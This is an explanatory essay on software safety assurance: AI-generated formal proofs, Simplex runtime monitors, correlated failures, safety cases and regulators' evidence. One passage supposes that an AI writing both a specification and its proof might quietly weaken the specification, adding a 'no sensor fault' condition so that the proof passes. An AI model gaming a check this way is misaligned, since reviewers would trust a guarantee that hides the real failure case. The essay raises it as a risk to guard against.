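The effort needed for formal proof is falling fast, because AI systems can now write very large proofs that computers can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped to find it. The proof is 17 million lines long, 85 times the length of seL4's, and is written in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

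De Millo and colleagues had used the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how proofs go wrong. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had solved it, and Time magazine announced the result, but the solution was mistaken. De Millo and colleagues argued that only other mathematicians could catch such errors. In 2026, nobody had to read the 17 million lines. People still had to check that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but it is short, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century.

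Results on software are similar but more modest. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for largely automatic verification, and on 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were small, self-contained exercises. Early in 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a more realistic case. Claude had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

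That property is short and obviously desirable, but it does not cover everything users want. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

Software like seL4 would gain most from proofs that took little effort to write. Its proofs took 11 person-years, while its specifications took about half a person-year, partly because the team generated one of them from a prototype. An AI system that wrote the proofs with negligible effort would remove most of the work specific to that kernel. It would also make it practical to prove software again after every change, which answers one of De Millo and colleagues' better objections. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini hoped that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that the set of such problems was still empty. That set is no longer empty, and the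 size of a program is becoming a weaker reason for not proving it. For instance, it is plausible to try to prove that a car's hand-written planning software never chooses a path through an object on its own map.

Faster proof-writing does not help to decide which objects belong on the map. A perception network would still have no specification, because nobody knows how to write one.

Even requirements that people can state clearly in words are hard to formalise. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) write that needing specialists to translate requirements into logic is a major obstacle to automation. In the studies they cite, language models have translated requirements with only limited accuracy. Yan and colleagues instead use templates, in which an engineer fills in a structured sentence and a program turns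 it into logic. Their examples include a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Templates reduce translation errors, but an engineer can still fill one in with the wrong requirement.

If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it could also weaken the specification to make the proof succeed. Suppose it cannot prove that the car brakes whenever the measured distance is below d, because the software does nothing while the sensor reports a fault. It could add "and the sensor reports no fault" to the property and prove that instead. The proof checker would accept this valid proof, but the car would not brake for an obstacle while the sensor reported a fault. A reviewer would have to notice the added condition and ask what the car does when the sensor reports a fault.

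## Can a small verified monitor make up for software that cannot be verified?

Engineers can prove a great deal about a small, hand-written program that works on measured numbers, but not about a perception network. One response is to leave the network unproved and run a small, provable program, called a runtime monitor, beside it. The monitor checks what the complex software is about to do, and a simple fallback takes over if the action would be dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, known as the Simplex architecture. Most of the safety claim would then depend on the monitor and the fallback.

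### How a monitor takes over

The system repeats the same cycle throughout its operation:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor checks whether the action would keep the vehicle inside a safe envelope, which is the set of situations from which the fallback can still prevent an accident.
3. If so, the vehicle carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback takes over with a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

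The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. In the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), for example, the "complex controller" is a human pilot, who may black out in a hard turn. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the predicted crash. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-G climb and then returns control.

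Suppose the jet is descending at 100 metres per second and needs one second to roll upright, losing 100 metres of height. It then pulls up at five Gs. One G only offsets gravity, so the other four slow the descent by about 39 metres per second every second, and stopping it takes another 100² ÷ (2 × 39), or 128 metres. The system must act at least 230 metres above the ground. If the jet is descending twice as fast, the system must act at about 710 metres. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

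Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual takeover on a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and end in a condition it can hold, such as level flight. Near the edge of the envelope, the software blends the pilot's commands with the backup manoeuvre, gradually increasing the manoeuvre's share from zero to 100%.

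In 14 tests over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and G-force, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. Fourteen successes alone show only that the failure probability is below about one in five, with 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends mainly on the mathematics and on how well the model matches the real aircraft.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the architecture to a simulated car driven by a neural network. The monitor looks for obstacles in lidar data with a conventional geometric method. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method.

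This rule also sets a safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, so the monitor is sure to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second can stop within that distance from about 36 mph. A person lying in the road is perhaps 0.3 metres high, and the monitor is sure to detect them only within 10 metres, which reduces the safe speed to about 19 mph.

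To imitate a missed obstacle, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed the commands with an obstacle in the way. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away, so it would cover a broken-down lorry but not a child running into the road.

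### Why the two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

The failure rates of the main software and the monitor can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If each mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000, independent failures would coincide in one situation in a million. But suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each program fails in a tenth of the hard ones and never in the others. Each still fails in one situation in 1,000, but both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. This happens even though neither program influences the other, because a failure of one shows that the situation is probably hard, which makes the other more likely to fail too.

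The classic evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested a popular proposal to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. The researchers gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

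Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates mean that two or more would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

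Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that majority voting among three of the versions still brought considerable benefits on average, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. It is difficult to know how much a particular system gains from them.

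Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how much a system's failure rate depends on whether its software versions fail independently. They considered three versions that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each vote. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Testers can't determine whether the failures are independent by measuring how often versions fail together, because an ultra-high reliability claim requires joint failures to be too rare to measure.

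The question is topical again because language models write code cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. If a single model writes them all, its coding patterns are another likely source of shared mistakes.

### A backup that may never fail

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply two probabilities. Their idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, where the main protection software had about 100,000 lines of code and nobody could plausibly call it fault-free. The hard-wired backup was so simple that it might have had no design faults. They therefore describe the backup by the probability that it is imperfect, meaning it contains at least one fault that could cause a critical failure.

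If either channel can shut down the reactor, a dangerous failure requires the main channel to fail and the backup to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. Whether the backup contains a fault is a fact about its design and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If both probabilities are known, a failure of the main channel on a hard demand therefore gives no information about whether the backup is perfect. The probability that both fail is at most the product:

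(chance that the main channel fails) × (chance that the backup is imperfect)

If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the bound for the pair is one failure in 100,000 demands. This figure averages a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and the pair never fails dangerously with a 1% chance that the backup adds nothing and the pair fails once in 1,000 demands.

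The calculation would not work for a backup known to fail on one demand in 100. The backup might fail every time the main channel does, and the pair would then be no more reliable than the main channel alone.

In practice, nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be connected. If the main channel fails in testing, she may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance for causes that make both channels fail together. They suggest one in 100,000, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. The total becomes about two failures in 100,000 demands.

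Making the backup ten times less likely to be imperfect reduces the total risk by less than half, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from common causes. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup is imperfect and gets a total risk of 1.1 in 100,000.

For a car or aircraft in continuous control, the same method gives a failure rate. If the main software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the upper bound on the combined system's dangerous failure rate is one in a million hours, before any allowance for shared causes. That is 100 times lower than the main software's rate, but still 1,000 times higher than aviation's limit.

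### Where would the one in 100 come from?

Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience of estimating a probability of imperfection. They chose one in 100 as a cautious example and thought values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 could be credible for thoroughly analysed software. A proof helps, but a verified monitor could still be imperfect because of faults in the specification, the proof tools or the connecting code, like those Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems.

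A developer's track record is hard to build too. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other knowledge would need to see 98 comparable monitors, all perfect, before putting the chance that the next one is imperfect at one in 100. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection by considering a "quasi-perfect" backup, but assessors still need evidence for that weaker property.

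Littlewood and Rushby also describe an approach that works even if the assessor's doubts about the two channels are related. She multiplies the claimed probabilities and adds the doubts. If she is 95% confident that the main channel fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that the backup's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, she can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. That is a strong claim, but 15% is a very large doubt for a safety-critical system.

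A one-in-100 chance that a car's monitor is imperfect is believable only if the monitor has a narrow job, such as detecting stationary objects above a certain height. A monitor that contains its own perception network will certainly misread some scenes, so the one-in-100 figure isn't believable for it.

### When the monitor shares the main software's weakness

A monitor that checks a planned path against the perception network's list of objects can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list. Even if the proof of the monitor is flawless, the monitor and the software it checks fail together. Giving the monitor separate sensors helps, although heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

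Even a separate monitor can depend on the system it checks. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was calculating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device measured the fuel levels, but the flight warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

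Bansal and colleagues tested a car with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. Without the monitor, the car finished all ten runs. With it, the car finished only one, because the monitor kept braking for an obstacle that was not in the way. To reduce this needless braking, they let the monitor use the network's estimate of where the lanes were. The car then finished seven of the ten runs, still without a collision.

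They proved that this does not weaken protection against a missed obstacle as long as the lane estimate is correct. But if the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the monitor may ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues call the two functions independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a hard scene could make both fail at once.

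### False alarms

Needless interventions by a monitor can cause accidents. Suppose a monitor checks a car ten times a second and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, or about once in 28 hours of driving. If one in 1,000 of those stops causes a crash, then at an average of 25 mph the monitor would cause about 1.4 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's fleet.

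Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. Its monitoring logic treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the system reset an electronic data link, and the main flight displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification, so a proof that it did would not have revealed the problem.

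People also stop trusting a monitor that interrupts them too often. The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they often annoyed pilots with early warnings, so some pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate did not change. The requirements for Auto GCAS, set out in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, therefore rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

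Researchers can now mathematically limit the chance of false alarms in some monitors of learned components. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions meant to show that a system will stay out of dangerous states. A certificate learned from data may be wrong, so the monitor gathers evidence against it during operation and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. The designer chooses the maximum chance of a false alarm per run. Settings that detect problems earlier can exceed that maximum by a bounded amount.

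A 5% limit on false alarms would still allow an average of 50 in 1,000 trips. Such a limit also does not ensure that the monitor catches real dangers, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### When there is no safe stop or simple envelope

Operators can shut down a reactor and leave it in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in a freeway lane or a dark intersection creates a new danger. Bansal and colleagues' main tests involved no other traffic, so nothing could run into the car when it braked. Pulling over would often be safer than stopping in the lane, but the fallback would have to find a gap in traffic and a clear place to stop, which requires much of the perception that the simple design was meant to avoid.

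If a system can't stop, engineers can keep a conventional controller in charge and limit what the learned one may add. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) does this for a simulated F-18 recovering from loss of control. A filter limits how far and how fast the combined commands can move the control surfaces. The combined controller gave the best overall results in simulation, but keeping the control surfaces within their limits does not guarantee that the aircraft will recover.

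Other hazards have no envelope that is both simple and useful. A pedestrian standing one metre from a car's path could step into it in about two thirds of a second at a normal walking pace. The car with the half-second reaction time could stop that quickly only if it were moving at about 2 mph. A monitor that allowed for every pedestrian stepping out would make city traffic too slow to be useful. If the monitor instead assumes that pedestrians will usually stay on the pavement, we need evidence of how often they don't, which a proof about the monitor can't supply.

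Traffic rules cause a different problem because the monitor would have to recognise what they apply to, and that is no easier to specify in a monitor than in the main software. The monitor would have to recognise a school bus and its extended stop arm to stop the car from passing, and interpret cones and signs to keep the car out of a closed lane.

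## Can several kinds of weak evidence add up to a strong case?

Safety-critical systems usually go into service based on a mixture of evidence, such as a few proofs, many tests, expert reviews and perhaps the record of an earlier model. A safety case is a structured argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some regulators require developers to file one. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see which evidence supports which claim, and which assumptions nobody has checked.

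### A safety case for a driverless cart

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless cart at up to 10 mph in a fenced yard in dry weather. A laser scanner looks for obstacles and a short program applies the brakes. The top claim is that when a person is in the cart's path, the cart fails to stop in time on fewer than one occasion in 1,000. Three sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
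|---|---|---|
| The scanner misses a person 15 metres ahead at most once in 2,000 times | 6,000 trials with dummies and no misses | The dummies reflect laser light as people do |
| The program brakes for every object reported within 15 metres | A formal proof | The connecting code passes on every report |
| The brakes fail to stop the cart within 8 metres at most once in 4,000 times | 12,000 recorded stops without a failure | Mechanics will maintain the brakes equally well in service |

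The numbers of trials come from the 3/p rule. If all three sub-claims hold, the cart fails at most 0.0005 + 0.00025 = 0.00075 of the time, which is below one in 1,000.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim or its evidence if true. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components. They distinguish undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think it false.

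One reviewer notices that the dummies wore bright jackets, while some of the yard's workers wear black waterproofs that reflect much less laser light. The scanner may still be good enough, but 6,000 successes with bright jackets do not show that it is. The company therefore repeats the trials with dummies in the darkest clothing that anyone wears in the yard.

Another reviewer points out that someone could step out from behind a container 3 metres ahead, but the cart needs about 7 metres to stop. This rebuts the top claim, because the cart would hit that person even if the scanner, program and brakes all worked perfectly. The company responds by limiting the cart to 3 mph near containers, so that it can stop in little more than a metre. The case then needs evidence for a new sub-claim, that the cart always detects when it is near a container.

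Some defeaters cannot be fully answered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that whoever approves the system must then accept the residual doubt.

### Evidence about the product or about the process?

Many certification schemes depend mainly on whether the developers followed prescribed practices. In 2007 the National Research Council committee argued that developers should instead produce a case for the particular system, and should be free to use any process that yields the evidence. The committee thought the link between good process and good software was real but too weak for process to serve as evidence of dependability. Inspecting a sample of a factory's identical items shows how good its process is, and so how good the rest are likely to be, but software teams rarely build the same thing twice. The committee still expected every case to contain some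 evidence about process, for instance to show that the software in service is the version the engineers analysed.

The computer scientist Daniel Jackson developed this argument in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*. One of his examples is a radiotherapy machine in Panama that gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001, although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it. He argues that the case for such a machine should show that no patient receives an excessive dose, not just that the software calculates the beam settings correctly. He also thinks an outsider should be able to check a case with much less effort than it took to build, and that developers should list every assumption they have not justified, so that the certifier knows who is responsible for it.

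Jackson and the committee seem right about this, because a company could follow every clause of a standard without anyone asking what the yard's workers wear. But direct evidence also consists of separate pieces, and someone has to judge how strongly they support the top claim when taken together.

### How confidence combines

Confidence falls when a claim needs several sub-claims to hold at once. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the cart's three sub-claims, her 5% doubts could add up to 15%, leaving her 85% confident that all three hold. With 20 such sub-claims, the doubts could add up to 100%.

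Confidence in a claim usually rises when several lines of evidence support it, but how much it rises depends on whether they could all be wrong together. Suppose the company tests the scanner with dummies and in simulation, and each method has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous weakness. If the methods are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%.

But suppose the company chose the dummies' clothing and programmed the simulator using the same laboratory measurements of how fabrics reflect laser light. There is a 5% chance that these measurements are wrong, in which case both methods miss the weakness. If the measurements are right, each method misses it about 5.3% of the time, which keeps each method's overall chance at 10%. The chance that both miss it is then

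0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent methods. A third method based on the same measurements would reduce it only to 5.0%, and no number of further ones could bring it below that. Trials with volunteers in their own work clothes would not depend on the measurements. Even if those trials also had a 10% chance of missing the weakness, adding them to the first two methods would reduce the combined chance to about 0.5%.

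Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument that software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg was a test of 4,602 demands without a failure, and the other was a proof that the program met its specification. The test could mislead if the oracle (the means of judging whether each output is correct) was wrong, and the proof could mislead if the specification was wrong. An assessor who doubts either the oracle or the specification will probably doubt the other, because both depend on someone's understanding of what the software should do.

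In one of their examples, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, but the model gave 4.5%. The second leg was well worth having, since it removed almost two thirds of the doubt, but multiplying would have understated the remaining doubt by a factor of about three.

They also found that a successful proof can reduce confidence. In their example, an assessor was 99.96% confident in the claim after 10,006 tests without a failure, but only 96.7% confident once the proof was added. She had been almost sure that the program contained at least one fault, though probably a rarely triggered one, so she didn't expect the proof to succeed. A wrong specification could explain the success, because they cautiously assume that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification. The proof therefore raised her estimate of the chance that the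 specification was wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If it was wrong, the oracle probably was too, and the tests would then be little evidence for the claim. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these starting beliefs look unrealistic, and they leave open whether the effect occurs with real experts.

### Putting a number on the whole case

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a top claim from confidence in the evidence beneath it. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 of these methods and found that all of them could give implausible answers. They often tested a method by altering an example its inventors had published and looking at the new result.

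Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe several of these tests in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. One method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that its list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%, even though an assessor who is almost certain that hazards are missing has little reason to call the system safe. Other methods average the confidence in each sub-claim. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

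Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these results. Assessors first judge whether the argument is logically sound, and would reject one that relied on a list of hazards they believed to be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that, in the splitting example, each smaller body of evidence should justify less confidence than the whole.

Their method can still give an odd result, in which adding evidence lowers confidence. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by the assessor's 90% confidence that the two are independent and diverse enough, and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The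 loss comes from the arithmetic, which treats any lack of independence as if it made both pieces of evidence worthless. Littlewood and Wright's assessor, by contrast, lost confidence because she learned something about the specification from the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such numbers only as a supplement to logical review, for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. That seems a reasonable use, as long as nobody mistakes the 89.5% for a measured probability.

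### How far combination can go

Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that passes a long test without failure and comes from a developer with a successful record. They concluded that an assessor should be more confident than with either piece of evidence alone, but not very much more.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's record, 20 successes in 20 projects leave a 4.5% chance that the next product will miss a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that a product that misses the limit fails once in 100,000 hours on average. It would still have a 90% chance of surviving a 10,000-hour test, which takes more than a year, so a test without failures reduces the 4.5% only to 4.1%. The expected failure rate is then still about 400 times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini thought that better ways of combining evidence might help to certify slightly higher levels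 of dependability, but would not bring ultra-high reliability much closer.

Assessors sometimes try to compensate for their remaining doubt by claiming less than they believe. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a component fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000. She might claim only that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, and treat that claim as certain because it is so cautious. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, calculates the worst case consistent with such a belief. Her belief allows a 1% chance that the component fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be about one in 100, ten times the figure she claimed. To justify one in 1,000 from a belief that the component fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, she would have to be about 99.91% sure of that belief.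 A long run without failures can improve these figures considerably, because a component that always fails would fail its first test.

Engineers can also change the system so that it needs a weaker claim. The main protection software at Sizewell B originally had a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure strongly enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that, given the backup system, one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable. The regulators accepted that limit on qualitative evidence, including the quality of the development and extensive static analysis. The statistical testing came only after they had licensed the reactor.

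### How safety cases fail

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that this work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The official review, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers.

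Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that the safety case had become essentially a paperwork exercise, and that a careful one would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. The people involved already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence that it wasn't.

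Other safety cases also contain flawed arguments, though the Nimrod case was unusually bad. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of fallacies, drawing partly on a survey of real safety arguments. The list includes leaving out key evidence, ignoring available evidence against a claim, and assuming that a whole system has a property because its parts do. The first version of the cart's case contained the last of these fallacies. Even if the scanner, program and brakes all met their sub-claims, the cart could still hit someone stepping out from behind a container.

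Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the safety case format itself encourages such mistakes. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away the rest. A neat diagram of claims and evidence may make this confirmation bias harder to notice. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case supports her objection, although its engineers could have filled in a hazard checklist just as carelessly.

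### Arguing against the system on purpose

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter kind of safety case, designed partly to deal with this problem. Developers must search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. As far as possible, each step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that the claim has to be true if the sub-claims are. For the cart, this rule would have forced someone to write down the assumption that no person can appear less than 8 metres ahead, which a reviewer could then have disputed. An argument is finished only when no credible new information would change the verdict.

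Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents counter-cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias. Developers can also reuse doubts raised in earlier projects. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies such doubts, called defeaters, from public safety cases, but leaves tests with users to future work.

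In principle, this is a good answer to Leveson because it requires the team to look for problems. Evidence that it works in practice is harder to find. A team that did not think of black waterproofs when designing the trials may not think of them when listing defeaters either, and a long list of answered defeaters can make the case look more complete than it is.

Independent reviewers may notice what the team overlooked. British nuclear guidance, quoted by Bishop and colleagues, calls for a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, and for an independent assessment of the test programme. But formal independence does not guarantee an effective review. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it shared responsibility for the failure.

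### Do reviewers catch flawed arguments?

Reviewers of safety cases face a harder task than the code inspectors in earlier experiments, who worked on a few hundred lines. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs as Judges* that reviewers may have to extract the argument from the documents before they can judge it, which may lead them to comment mainly on its presentation. Reviewers also usually know less about the system than the people who built it.

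Studies of people who assess safety cases have mostly collected opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby report that few participants were enthusiastic about expressing confidence as a number, and that some doubted whether anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement that way. Such surveys do not measure how many bad arguments assessors would accept. The assessors' own estimates of that number would be a poor guide if they are as overconfident as the professional programmers in Basili and Selby's experiment.

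Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They gave four published cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and collected 960 reviews using different instructions and criteria. One case concerned a pump that gives patients painkillers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that the case contained no evidence for the claim that the pump's design deals with the danger of an overdose. Gemini identified the same gap but also wrongly reported that a claim about underdosing had no support. This error seems to have occurred because the two claims had the same label.

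The models also rated the quality of each case, and their ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are far weaker than the best ones available now, so the experiment probably understates what AI reviewers can do. It also didn't measure what share of flaws the models caught, because there was no public set of cases with known flaws. Instead, one of the researchers rated the reviews for qualities such as usefulness. Researchers could measure that share for both human and AI reviewers by planting flaws in realistic safety cases and counting how many each reviewer finds, as they already do with code.

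### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case can also become wrong after a good review, because the software changes and the evidence no longer matches it. Recent tools are designed to keep the two consistent. For their nuclear inspection robot, Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that rewrites the relevant part of the argument whenever there is a change in the results from PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

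Yan and colleagues' method covers more of the process. Once a requirement is in logical form, their software sends it to a suitable verification tool and inserts the result into the safety case. The software can repeat these steps automatically after a design change, but a person has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

This removes a lot of clerical work and should prevent an old proof from supporting a new program. It does much less to check assumptions. In one of the sample arguments that Yan and colleagues reproduce, the claim that a control system is acceptably safe rests partly on its developers having dealt with every identified hazard. The argument assumes that they have identified all the hazards, and repeating the proofs does not test that assumption.

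Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors that would check some assumptions while the robot is working, such as those about its sensor data, and reopen a claim when an assumption behind it fails. So far they have built only the part of their system used before deployment. The monitors could check only assumptions that someone had written down. If the yard's workers switched to darker waterproofs, every proof about the cart's program would still hold, and a person would have to notice that the scanner trials no longer applied.

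## What do regulators accept as enough?

Regulators have to approve or refuse a system on evidence that falls short of proof. Aviation authorities rely mainly on evidence that the developer worked carefully. Newer rules for driverless cars rely more on a safety case and on reports from cars in service.

| Rules | Claim required | Evidence accepted | Who checks | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
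| Airliner software, US and Europe | Catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, and the software meets the objectives for its level | Development records, reviews, tests, coverage, some proofs | Aviation authority, partly through manufacturers' staff | Re-verification of changes, failure reports, power to ground aircraft |
| United Nations | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent and careful human's | Audited safety management, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | National authorities | Monitoring and incident reports |
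| European Union | Risk no higher than with manual driving | Safety documents, scenario tests, simulation | Approval authority or its technical service | Reports from service |
| California | Hardware, software and operations are safe | Safety case and test mileage | State motor vehicle department | Reports, limits on fleets, loss of permit |
| US federal | Equipment meets federal standards, and the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | Manufacturer's own certification | Manufacturer, before sale | Defect investigations and recalls |
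| Britain | Safe and legal driving, at the level of a careful and competent human | Details still to come | Government | The authorised company stays responsible |

### How aviation approves software

American and European authorities accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. Engineers first assess the whole aircraft and give each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

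| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Coverage expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major: heavy crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

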